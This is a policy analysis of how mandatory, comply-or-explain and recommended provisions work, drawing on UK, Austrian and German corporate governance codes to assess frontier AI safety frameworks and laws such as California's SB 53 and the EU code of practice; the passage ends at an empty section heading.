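# Do tiered mandatory and recommended provisions make AI safety frameworks effective?

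## How mandatory, comply-or-explain and recommended provisions work

Provisions differ in what happens when an organisation does not follow them. Breaching a mandatory provision is unlawful or otherwise punishable, whatever reasons the organisation gives. A comply-or-explain provision lets an organisation depart from it if the organisation discloses the departure and the reasons for it. This form began in British corporate governance in the early 1990s. A recommended provision is advice, and an organisation has no duty to follow it or to explain why it did not.

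Many rulebooks mix mandatory, comply-or-explain and recommended provisions. The rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly do the same. Some of these companies' safety duties now come from statute, while other expectations come from soft law, meaning codes, standards, guidelines and pledges that the law does not directly enforce. Whether this mix makes AI safer depends on what each kind of provision achieves, and older fields such as company governance and airport design have decades of experience with that question.

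The Austrian Working Group for Corporate Governance's *Austrian Code of Corporate Governance* (2025) labels each of its rules for listed companies L (legal requirement), C (comply or explain) or R (recommendation). Under an L rule, a company must put the resolutions of its general meeting on its website by the second working day after the meeting. Keeping them there for at least five years is an R rule, so a company that takes them down after one year does not have to disclose or explain this. Under a C rule, papers for a meeting of the supervisory board, the body that oversees the managers, should generally be ready a week ahead. A company that sends them out two days ahead still complies with the code if it reports the departure and gives its reasons. In compliance figures, "compliant" therefore covers both companies that follow the rule and companies that explain why they don't.

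Whether a provision is mandatory can also depend on the company it applies to. Some L rules in the Austrian code rest on statutes that cover only companies listed in Austria. The working group treats these as C rules for unlisted companies, which may therefore depart from them if they explain why.

### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025 and that nine elements recur across them.

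Most of the elements fit together as a sequence. The developer names a capability threshold, such as a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon (9 of the 12 policies have thresholds). It sets times for testing its models (9) and tries to elicit their full capabilities, since a weaker test would understate the danger (7). If a model reaches the threshold, the developer strengthens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run (11). It also adds safeguards on use, such as limits on who gets access (12). If the protections are not ready, the developer holds back the release (9) or halts development (8). All 12 policies also cover accountability, meaning who oversees the process, and how the company will update the document. METR counted which subjects the policies cover, so these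 figures are not evidence that companies do what they wrote.

A framework has no fixed legal status. One that a company publishes voluntarily is a kind of soft law that the company makes for itself. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the maximum fine for not following it as one million dollars per violation. This legal duty to follow one's own published framework, called an adherence duty, gives companies a reason to choose their verbs carefully, because "we will" is much easier to enforce than "we may".

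The laws also set different thresholds for "frontier" models. SB 53 starts at 10^26 computing operations used in training, while the EU presumes that its safety duties for the most advanced models apply from 10^25.

### One practice in three forms

A government might want an outsider to test each new model before its developer releases it. This is one form of third-party assessment, a check of an organisation's practices or claims by a body it does not control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the usual argument that an outside check could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than purely internal review. A drafter could make this testing mandatory, comply-or-explain or recommended.

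| Kind of provision | Possible wording | If the developer releases a model without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | "A developer shall not release a frontier model until an independent evaluator has tested it for severe risks." | It has broken the rule and faces a penalty, however good its reasons. |
| Comply-or-explain | "A developer shall have an independent evaluator test each frontier model before release, or publish, by the release date, the fact that it did not and its reasons." | It has done nothing wrong if it publishes the departure and the reasons. Silence would be the breach. |
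| Recommended | "A developer should have an independent evaluator test each frontier model before release." | Nothing follows, and outsiders may never find out. |

Real provisions can mix these types. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that AI companies may sign. Signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before its release, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and failed to appoint one. A company whose search fails must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The clause allows exceptions, as comply-or-explain provisions do, but it fixes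 the acceptable reasons in advance, and companies cannot offer their own.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends independent testing, but only for security. Developers "shall" test what they release and "should" use independent testers to do it.

A July 2026 bill in the US Congress would make a somewhat different check mandatory. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large frontier developer "shall retain a third party" every year to audit whether it has complied with its own framework. Such an audit can catch a company that skipped its own procedures, but it does not test a particular model, and a new model could be released between audits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also have a licensed outside body assess, on an ongoing basis, whether the very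 largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

### Wording and legal force

Drafters can use "shall" in voluntary documents as well as in laws. The UK government's AI security code defines it as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A developer that ignores every "shall" in that code breaks no law by doing so, though other laws may cover the same conduct. However, a developer can't honestly claim to follow the code if it skips a "shall" provision, though it can if it skips only a "should".

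Other provisions also sound more binding than they are. The European Commission calls its code of practice "a voluntary tool", although the text repeatedly uses "will ensure". The binding duties are in the EU's AI Act, and a company that declines to sign the code has to show by other means that it meets them. In Austria, the rule that managers "shall not" hold more than four supervisory board seats outside their own group is a comply-or-explain (C) rule, so a manager can hold six if the company explains why. The FRONTIER Act uses mandatory wording and sets penalties of up to a million dollars per violation per day, but it binds nobody because it is still a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* page on LegiScan, a bill tracker, lists it as pending before a House committee.

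Mildly worded provisions can also be binding. "We test our models before release" is only a description in a company's voluntary document, but if the company has a legal duty to adhere to that document, a state can fine it for not testing. To find out how binding a provision is, one has to check who can punish a breach and under what power, because the verb is at best a hint.

### How a provision without a penalty can work

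A mandatory provision gets its force from punishment. A comply-or-explain provision puts pressure on a reluctant company only if the company discloses whether it has adopted the practice, someone able to judge the disclosure reads it, and that reader can impose consequences for a poor answer, for instance by selling the company's shares, taking business elsewhere or opening an inquiry.

Comply-or-explain depends on whether the people reading an explanation can judge it and act on it. Suppose a developer releases a model without an outside evaluation and writes that its internal testing was sufficient. A business customer could switch to another supplier but probably cannot tell whether the statement is true. An independent specialist may see that it is false but have no power over the company. A regulator with technical staff might have both the knowledge and the power. The EU arrangement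 for companies that do not sign the code comes close to this. As Kodama and Chen note, the Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

Companies don't have to disclose whether they follow a recommended provision, so pressure to follow it usually doesn't build unless they volunteer the information or outsiders uncover it.

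### What "effective" can mean

People who call a code effective may have any of four things in mind, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Declared compliance, meaning what an organisation says it follows rather than what it has been shown to do, is the easiest kind to measure. In *Acceptance of Corporate Governance in Germany and Austria*, Wagner (2015) examined the governance reports of the 30 companies in Germany's leading share index and the 20 in Austria's. On average, companies reported following 97.2% of their national code's principles in Germany and 98.3% in Austria. The method probably inflated these self-reported figures, because it gave all principles equal weight, including legal rules and recommendations. Few companies will say in an annual report that they are breaking the law, and none has to mention a recommendation that it skipped.

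An explanation is informative if a reader can tell from the stated reasons whether the departure was sensible. Wagner warns that companies may whitewash their departures. A code could also have near-perfect declared compliance while the few explanations companies give are worthless.

A provision changes practice when it leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done. A developer that has always hired outside evaluators will satisfy a rule on outside evaluation whether it is mandatory, comply-or-explain or recommended, but the rule has not changed its practice. To show changed practice, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without the provision, for example by comparing the companies it covers with companies it does not, or with the years before it took effect.

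Reducing risk is the goal of these provisions and the hardest effect to establish. A rule may cause a developer to hire an evaluator whose tests then miss the danger. This is a concern for AI because, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Catastrophes are also rare, so a few years without one provide little evidence of whether a safeguard works.

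### An illustrative decision model

A simple model with invented numbers helps show why the same company may react differently to each kind of provision. A practice costs the company 10 and brings it a benefit of 4, so complying has a net cost of 6. The company complies if the expected cost of skipping the practice is higher than 6. Under comply-or-explain, writing an explanation costs 1, and a weak explanation may lead to a loss of 10, for example from losing investors or customers. Under a mandatory provision, the company pays a fine of 50 if the regulator detects the breach.

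| Provision | Expected cost of skipping | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0 | Skips |
| Comply-or-explain, 0.2 probability of the loss | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | Skips and explains |
| Comply-or-explain, 0.6 probability of the loss | 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 | Complies |
| Mandatory, 10% chance of detection | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Breaks the rule |
| Mandatory, 20% chance of detection | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Complies |

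The company follows the comply-or-explain provision if the probability of the loss is above 50%, and the mandatory rule if the chance of detection is above 12%. A comply-or-explain provision with attentive readers can therefore change this company's behavior when a law with weak inspection does not. If the fine were below 6, the company would break the mandatory rule even if it were certain to be caught.

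A company that the practice fits badly might face a net cost of 20 for complying. Under comply-or-explain, it skips the practice and explains why, even at the higher probability, because skipping has an expected cost of only 7. A mandatory provision with a 50% chance of detection raises that expected cost to 25, so the company complies. This wastes money if some companies have sound reasons to do things another way. But if the practice protects the public from a disaster whose costs would mostly fall on others, the company's own net cost is the wrong measure, and it is a mistake to let the company skip the practice by explaining.

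The model assumes that the company tells the truth, but under comply-or-explain a company could also declare compliance and do nothing. If a false declaration has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure brings a loss of 40, the expected loss is 2. That is less than the loss of 3 from an honest explanation when readers are inattentive. Putting more pressure on companies that explain, without checking those that claim to comply, could therefore lead some to declare compliance falsely instead of explaining their departure honestly.

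The model also treats reputation only as something a company can lose by giving a weak explanation, whereas some companies want to be seen doing more than they must. VERBUND, an Austrian electricity company, says on its *Austrian Corporate Governance Code* page that it strives to follow the R rules too; under the model, it would skip them. This is again declared compliance, but a company with nothing to gain would be unlikely to bother declaring it. The model also omits professional norms. Engineers and auditors may insist on a practice because their field regards it as basic competence, without calculating whether it is worthwhile.

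Uncertainty about what a rule requires can lead companies to do more or to do less. The EU chapter calls for "adequately qualified" evaluators and "state-of-the-art" methods, and neither phrase sets a clear threshold. A cautious company may do more than a regulator would have demanded. Another may choose the least demanding reading it can defend, and the regulator then has to establish what the rule meant before it can prove a violation.

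## The UK Corporate Governance Code: who reads the explanations

Comply-or-explain comes from the Cadbury Report, which a British committee published in 1992 after scandals at companies such as Polly Peck and Maxwell. Board Agenda's *Governance rethink enforced compliance* (2018) describes heavy losses from these scandals for investors, employees and creditors, and damage to the City of London's reputation. The committee recommended a voluntary code of best practice, with each listed company stating whether it followed the code and giving reasons wherever it did not. One rule was that the same person should not be both chairman and chief executive, because the chairman leads the board that supervises the chief executive.

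Later committees set a higher standard for the reasons companies gave. According to Board Agenda, the Greenbury Report of 1995 required companies to "explain and justify" a departure, and the Hampel Report of 1998 expected the explanation to reflect the company's special circumstances.

Today's UK Corporate Governance Code has broad principles and more specific provisions. Companies have to apply the principles and describe how they do so. One principle is that the chair should show objective judgement throughout their tenure. The provisions are comply-or-explain. Provision 19 limits a chair to nine years from first joining the board, but a company can keep its chair for a tenth year if it explains why, for example because it needs time to hand over to a successor.

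As Flockhart explains in *Corporate Reporting* (2026), the UK Listing Rules require a company that does not comply with a provision to disclose this and give its reasons. Hiding a departure therefore breaks the rules, but giving a weak reason probably doesn't, because no rule sets out what an explanation must contain and no regulator has to approve it.

Investors are expected to judge companies' explanations. Under an earlier edition of the code, "It is for shareholders and others to evaluate the company's statement." *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) describes how this should work. Shareholders read the explanations and take them into account when they buy, sell or vote. Unjustified departures from the code then lower the share price, which directors want to keep high. The arrangement needs no inspectors, and the people judging the company have their own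 money at stake. In a 2002 McKinsey study cited in the paper, investors said they would pay an average premium of 14% for well-governed European and North American companies.

### The regulator's annual reviews

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, reads a sample of annual reports each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) covers 100 randomly selected listed companies, including large, medium-sized and small ones. The FRC changes the sample every year, so the reviews do not follow the same companies over time. Their main aim is to identify trends and examples of good reporting. Under a separate programme on corporate reporting, the FRC can write to a company with questions, according to its *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026).

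In the 2022 governance review, 73 companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision. The number fell to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) reported 39 out of 100 companies doing so.

Most of the fall came in 2024, and the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes it mainly to one provision, which asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of the workforce. Companies had gradually moved away from older contracts that did not comply, and by 2025 only three in the sample were still explaining a departure from the provision. This looks like a change in practice as well as in reporting, though the reviews can't show how much of it the code caused.

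The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. That year's review was the first under the 2024 edition of the code, and the make-up of the sample had changed. The FRC also assessed small companies separately for the first time and found that they departed from the code slightly more often. Chance may have contributed too. The gap was 14 companies, just outside the usual 95% margin of error, which is about 13 for two random samples of 100.

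All these figures count only disclosed departures, so they omit companies that depart from the code without saying so. A falling count could mean that more companies follow the code or that more conceal their departures.

The FRC's comments on the quality of explanations have changed less than its counts of departures. The 2023 review, quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, found that some companies gave only a timeline for complying and didn't explain their departures. It also found boilerplate without enough detail to convince a reader. In 2024 the FRC was still reminding companies to be clear and give enough detail. The FRC (2025) announced that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations, but the review itself also found some that were narrow and unclear. In 2026 the FRC called the quality "inconsistent". It is hard to tell whether explanations improved, because the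 2025 review counts departures precisely but describes the quality of explanations in words such as "some" and "a minority".

One of the FRC's examples concerns Provision 21, under which a board should have an outsider lead a review of its performance at least every three years. Eight companies explained a departure from this provision. The FRC paraphrases a weak explanation, in which the company used an anonymous internal questionnaire and considered that sufficient. A reader can't tell when an outsider last reviewed the board, why none did this time, or whether one will next year. In the stronger example, the company says that its board had changed so much in three years that an external review would have had limited benefit, and that it had used a third-party survey in its internal reviews.

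The stronger explanation is more informative. However, this company had been due for an external review in 2021 and had relied on internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024. If independent testing of AI models were a comply-or-explain provision, a developer could likewise postpone it at every release and give a well-written reason each time.

### How informative the explanations are

Academics have counted good and bad explanations. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 large and medium-sized non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004. They checked each available annual report against eight provisions, which produced 10,288 observations, each recording whether a company complied with one provision in one year. Companies complied in 84.7% of them.

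The researchers then sorted the departures according to whether the company gave a specific explanation, a general one or none. A specific explanation had to mention circumstances of the company that a reader could verify. GlaxoSmithKline met this test by saying, among other things, that its executives' contracts, which had notice periods longer than a year, helped protect the drug company's intellectual property. Reuters failed it when it declined to name a senior independent director, to whom shareholders and others can take concerns about the chairman, because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". The test was lenient, since the researchers did not ask whether a specific reason made business sense.

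Companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures, although the code required one. Of every hundred observations, roughly ninety showed compliance and ten were departures. Of those ten, about two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one.

The average explanation improved after 2001, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, because companies with poor explanations switched to full compliance sooner than the others. Individual companies did not get better at explaining themselves, and most repeated the same explanation until they switched. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues take this as a sign that any pressure on companies was to comply, with little interest in better explanations.

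Seidl and colleagues examined the types of argument that companies used. They found 708 departures from governance code provisions in statements that 257 British and German companies published in 2006. Two of the researchers coded passages independently, compared results and revised the categories until they agreed. The 129 British companies were among the largest on the London Stock Exchange, and 67 of them declared full compliance with all 48 provisions. The explanations from the other 62 were distributed as follows.

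| What the company gave | Share of UK explanations |
|---|---|
| A reason tied to its situation, such as a director's sudden exit or a recent stock market listing | 52% |
| A description of what it did instead, without a reason | 17% |
| Only the fact of the departure, sometimes with a statement that it would comply later | 15% |
| An "empty" justification with no explanatory content | 9% |
| An objection to the provision itself or a general problem with applying it | 7% |

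Almost a quarter of the British departures had no proper justification, compared with almost half in Germany. The British figure rises to about 40% if you include the companies that only described their alternative.

These results are better than those of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, who found specific reasons for only about a fifth of departures. But Seidl and colleagues looked at larger companies in a later period, covered the whole code, and classified explanations by the kind of argument, without requiring details that a reader could verify. Neither study can establish whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and some companies may have given their main shareholders a fuller account in private.

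### Whether investors react

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used share returns to test whether investors paid attention to explanations. They formed one portfolio of companies that either complied fully or gave specific explanations, and another of companies whose explanations were general or missing. The first portfolio returned 5% more a year on average. When two of the researchers compared companies of similar size and ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year. Companies that departed from the Code but explained why in specific terms did about as well as companies that complied.

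The researchers conclude that investors mostly ignored the explanations, although the difference in returns might look like a market reward for good ones. Investors who used this information would have bought shares in the good explainers and sold shares in the poor ones, and prices would have adjusted until the difference in later returns shrank. A gap of 12% a year suggests that few investors were doing this.

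This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising, and thought it probably differed between the groups. The gap also doesn't show that better explanations would raise a company's returns, because well-run companies may simply write better reports.

The supermarket chain Morrison shows what can happen when investors don't press a company early. It departed from six of the eight provisions and had no audit committee and no non-executive directors, who are board members who do not manage the business day to day. In its report for 2004, the company said only that the directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. In 2004 Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its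 106-year history, followed by three more. Shareholder pressure led to change only then. The first non-executive director joined in March 2005, and four more independent ones followed by September. By July 2005 the shares had lagged the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, by nearly 40%.

*Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) found signs of a similar pattern among FTSE 100 companies with an established record of departures from the code, where investors' tolerance seemed to be linked to share performance. Investors probably use this shortcut because a share price is easy to look up, while judging whether a company's own arrangement is better than the code's takes work. MacNeil and Li describe the link as "prima facie", and Seidl and colleagues criticise their examination of the explanations as rather unsystematic, so the finding is weaker than the Morrison case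 might make it seem.

Investors who wait for bad results can still replace a board afterwards. With severe AI risks, the harm might be irreversible by then.

### Pressure to declare full compliance

Investors can count a company's departures from the Code without reading its explanations for them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues quote a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times* from Richard Hopper, chairman of the publisher Informa. Hopper complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box.

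The FRC similarly says in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) that some stakeholders have turned the code into "a compliance exercise, from which companies feel they cannot depart". It warns investors and proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, against favouring strict compliance over effective governance. A company that expects them to distrust any departure may adopt an arrangement that suits it badly just to declare full compliance.

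A company may also declare full compliance without changing anything. In its reviews, the FRC found several companies that reported full compliance but had clearly departed from a provision without disclosing it. HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) had already noted that an unexpectedly high number of sampled companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports. A company has little reason to explain its departures honestly if nobody checks claims of compliance.

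Investors reply, according to KPMG's *Moving away from comply or else* (2024), that they have little choice but to treat departures as failures when most explanations lack detail about the company. Each side's behaviour reinforces the other's, since companies have little incentive to write careful explanations that nobody reads, and investors have little incentive to read boilerplate.

Changes in share ownership may have made this worse. In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of comply-or-explain who worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that the approach has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have limited resources to engage with each one, so a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions risks criticism for little gain. The writer proposes dropping comply-or-explain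 and having companies describe how they apply the principles.

However, companies may overestimate the danger. KPMG also observes that companies that departed from the code have generally not met an unreasonable shareholder backlash, and proxy advisers say that they do highlight explanations to investors, according to notes from The Boardroom Path, a podcast. Voting advice on a related target also suggests some flexibility. *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, reports that a third of companies in the FTSE 250, the index of medium-sized listed companies, missed a target of 40% women on boards. Glass Lewis recommended voting against a proposal for this reason only 18 times. That target comes from a separate review, so this is only indirect evidence of how advisers treat departures from the code.

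The FRC's guidance asks both sides to change. A good explanation should:

- set out the background and name the provision;
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative;
- consider the risks and describe what the company is doing about them;
- say whether and when the company intends to comply;
- be understandable and persuasive.

Guidance from the FRC (2026) encourages investors and their advisers to write voting policies that allow well-explained departures from the Code. The guidance is not binding, and it will work only if the investors who now skim explanations choose to read them. It probably contributed little to the rise in departures in 2026, because the FRC published it in mid-March, when companies with December year-ends were already starting to release their annual reports.

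### The case for flexibility

Despite these failings, supporters can point to large changes in British boardrooms. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) states that combining the roles of chairman and chief executive was common in 1992. In the 2006 statements that Seidl and colleagues studied, only six of 129 companies reported departing from the provision against it. The FRC also credits the code with making fully independent audit committees normal well before EU law required even one independent member.

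Figures from Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest that the code changed practice. Over the study period, the share of companies following the provision on one-year service contracts for executives rose from 35% to 80%, and the share following the provision on a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. These were the largest increases among the eight provisions, and both provisions were new or stricter in the 1998 edition of the code. That makes the code a plausible cause, although the study had no comparison group of companies not subject to the code.

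Flexibility may also let drafters ask for more. A law has to be one that every company can reasonably meet, whereas a comply-or-explain provision can describe what would be best for most of them. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, made this argument in a 2015 speech. Bischoff added that 94% of companies in 2014 had complied with all the provisions or all but one or two, though this figure reflects only the compliance that companies declared.

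Drafters can also learn from departures. An earlier edition of the code barred chairmen from sitting on the committee that sets executives' pay. Many companies refused to follow this provision, and the drafters eventually accepted their objection and changed it. If the rule had been mandatory, these companies would have had to obey it or break the law while they argued for a change. This feedback comes disproportionately from big companies, though. Objections to a provision's content made up 28% of explanations from the 30 largest British companies that Seidl and colleagues studied, but only 3% from the 50 smallest.

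The code could work even if few investors read the explanations. Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *The UK Corporate Governance Code Principle of 'Comply or Explain'*, argue that visible compliance can help establish norms that shape how directors behave, although it does not reliably show that a board is effective. If so, the code's main effect is on behaviour in the boardroom, which compliance rates do not measure.

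Companies need some room for unusual circumstances, such as a director resigning without notice and leaving the board short of independent members. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that a mandatory rule with a grace period would also deal with such cases. Temporary circumstances like these accounted for about a quarter of the British explanations in the study by Seidl and colleagues, so part of the apparent demand for flexibility is a demand for more time to comply.

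Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest a way to decide which provisions should stay flexible. For each provision, they divide the frequency of specific explanations by the frequency of missing ones. They treat a specific explanation as a sign that the company has a good reason to depart from the provision, and a missing one as a sign that it is misusing the option to depart. Specific explanations clearly outnumbered missing ones for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee, so flexibility seemed valuable there.

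The ratio was below one for the provisions on the minimum share of non-executive directors, the independence of those directors, and the pay committee. Compliance with the first two was already 98% and 95%, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory. MacNeil and Li went further and concluded that the whole code could become part of company law.

The ratio is a useful start, but it weights every departure equally. In AI safety, one unjustified departure from a critical safeguard could matter more than dozens of sensible departures from a minor one.

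### Provision 29 and what boards must declare

Outsiders can often check whether a company follows the provisions discussed so far, for instance by looking at who sits on a committee. But Provision 29 of the 2024 code concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors, fraud and other failures, and outsiders usually can't see whether these work. According to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026), the board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The review covers all material controls, including those over finances, operations, reporting and compliance with the law.

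The board then has to declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective. According to The Boardroom Path, Provision 29 is designed to let the board decide which controls count as material and how to word the declaration. The provision is still comply-or-explain.

Provision 29 applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and the first reports under it are due from 2027. In the FRC's 2025 review, more than half of the sampled companies mentioned it. A year later, 92 of 100 reported that they were preparing for it. The provision carries no direct penalty, but it seems to have prompted a lot of preparation. These are again the companies' own accounts, though, and the work may not have improved their controls.

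Investors will find it difficult to judge declarations made under Provision 29. In 2026 the FRC found that companies too often reported what their boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result. The declarations could have the same weakness, and only someone with access to the company could test them.

Some investment professionals wanted such a test. In *CFA Society UK Response to Corporate Governance Code Consultation*, their professional body calls the directors' own statement a compromise and still favours having auditors validate it. It puts the annual cost at less than 0.005% of the £5.1 trillion market value of the companies' debt and equity, or under about £255 million, which it considers acceptable.

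## Germany and Hong Kong: company codes with three levels of obligation

Unlike the UK code, the German and Hong Kong codes also contain recommended provisions. Comparing the levels within one code gives some idea of how the level of obligation itself matters.

*The Governance System of Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026) describes the German code, which dates from 2002. The code's principles summarise what statutes already require. Its "shall" recommendations go further, and the Stock Corporation Act obliges the boards of listed companies to declare every year whether they follow them and to explain any departure. Boards do not have to declare or explain departures from its "should" suggestions. A German "recommendation" is therefore a comply-or-explain provision, and a German "suggestion" is equivalent to a recommendation in most other codes.

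One passage of the code contains both levels. Employees "shall" have a protected way to report suspected lawbreaking in the company, and third parties "should" have one too. A company has to disclose and explain the lack of a channel for employees, but not the lack of one for third parties such as suppliers.

A commission appointed by the justice minister writes the code. Its members include senior managers and supervisory board members of listed companies, along with investors, academics and auditors.

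### Which German companies depart from the code

*Corporate Governance Report 2025* (Niessen-Ruenzi and v. Werder, 2025) divided the comply-or-explain provisions into 132 items and recorded how often 337 listed companies rejected each one. The DAX, MDAX and SDAX are the indices of large, medium-sized and smaller companies. The Prime Standard and General Standard are segments of the Frankfurt exchange, and the General Standard requires less disclosure.

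| Group | Companies | Average rejection rate | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | 38 | 1.73% | 2% |
| MDAX | 46 | 2.65% | 3% |
| SDAX | 64 | 5.68% | 9% |
| Other Prime Standard | 109 | 8.97% | 25% |
| General Standard | 80 | 29.39% | 61% |
| All | 337 | 11.51% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Multiplying the number of companies by the rejection rate gives about 2,351 for the General Standard and 3,879 for the whole sample. The General Standard's share is therefore 61%, although its 80 companies make up only 24% of the sample. Without them, the average rejection rate would fall from 11.5% to about 6%.

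A few companies may account for much of this. Every item had at least ten rejections among the 80 General Standard companies, including the item asking managers to disclose conflicts of interest, which no company in the other groups rejected. The most likely reason is that about ten companies reject the whole code. If so, they would account for about a quarter of all the rejections in the sample.

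The legal duty is the same for every group in the table, so the level of obligation can't explain why rejection rates run from under 2% to almost 30%. Pressure from outside shareholders might explain the difference. In *Study of the German Corporate Governance Code Compliance*, Strenger, Beyenbach and colleagues found that, among 76 DAX and MDAX companies, compliance was higher in larger companies and in those with more shares in free float, meaning not held by large long-term owners. Concentrated ownership is common in Germany. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger cite OECD figures showing that the three largest shareholders together hold more than half the equity in 62% of German companies, against 20% in the UK. A controlling family doesn't need an annual declaration to learn how the board works, and it may have chosen the arrangement itself.

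Some provisions are also enforced from outside the code. The law firm Heuking's *More with Less?* (2026) notes that companies must meet certain provisions before their shares can enter a DAX index. The index rules refer, for example, to the code's 90-day deadline for annual accounts, although they allow a grace period. No DAX company rejected that deadline, while 61% of General Standard companies did.

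Small companies can have good reasons for departing from the code. Heuking points out that companies with only three supervisory board members have had to explain why they have no committees, when committees would plainly make no sense for them. Over half of General Standard companies rejected the provision on forming committees. But the largest companies rejected one provision more often than smaller ones did. The code limits how many outside supervisory board seats a company's managers may hold, and 24% of DAX companies rejected the limit, against 3% of the other Prime Standard companies, probably because managers of the largest companies get more invitations.

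### Full compliance and the provisions of 2022

Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger studied the 2025 compliance declarations of the 38 DAX companies that German law requires to make them. Of these, 18 declared full compliance, compared with 11 of 37 in 2021. Part of the increase may be due to Porsche AG and Porsche SE leaving the index, since both had reported many departures from the code.

The other 20 companies reported 60 departures, nine of them by Volkswagen. Thirty-seven of the 60 concerned managers' pay, 18 the composition of the supervisory board and five appointments to the management board.

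Sixty departures across 38 companies and 62 provisions is a rate of 2.5%, compared with the 1.7% that Niessen-Ruenzi and v. Werder found for the DAX. Much of the difference probably comes from how finely the researchers divided the text. For example, seven companies departed from a provision on share-based pay, but each rejected only one part of it. Each case counts as a whole departure if the provision is treated as one item, but as half a departure if it is split into two. Compliance rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies cover the same code.

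None of the 60 departures concerned the seven provisions that the commission added or revised in 2022, which cover topics such as sustainability, internal controls and the expertise of audit committees. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger suggest that companies may have adopted the new practices quickly, or that the commission may only have written down what large companies were already doing. Telling which is right would require knowing what these companies did in 2021, but their declarations from that year predate the changes.

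The DAX figures alone overstate how widely companies accept the new provisions. General Standard companies rejected 31% of the new items, slightly more than the 29% of old ones. One new item asks companies to comment on the effectiveness of their internal controls, much as the UK's Provision 29 does. Within three years, every DAX company declared compliance with it, but 17% of the other Prime Standard companies and 28% of General Standard companies rejected it.

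### Precautionary departures and false declarations

Some German companies report departures that they may not have made. Under the code, a company shall reappoint a manager more than a year before the current term ends only in "special circumstances". One DAX company thought its chief executive's early reappointment met this test but declared a departure as a precaution. Nine of the 60 departures in 2025 were precautionary, and the companies most often blamed vague wording in the code. Strenger and colleagues had already called the habit "questionable" when they examined declarations from 2017.

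A company may depart from the German code, but the law requires it to declare truthfully whether it has done so and whether it plans to in the coming year. According to Heuking, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and most legal scholars hold that a company must correct its declaration during the year if it was wrong from the start or if the company changes its plans. A revision of the code doesn't trigger this duty. A company unsure whether it complies therefore takes less legal risk by declaring a departure than by declaring compliance.

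Precautionary declarations make German compliance look slightly worse than it is. Concealed departures like those the FRC found in Britain would make it look better, but Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger took the declarations at face value and did not look for any. They propose a mandatory check of each declaration's accuracy. The code currently calls only for boards to agree with their auditor that the auditor will report any errors found during the ordinary audit.

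In *Work of the Commission in 2025*, the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code announced practical guidance on declarations for the following year.

### What companies do about suggestions

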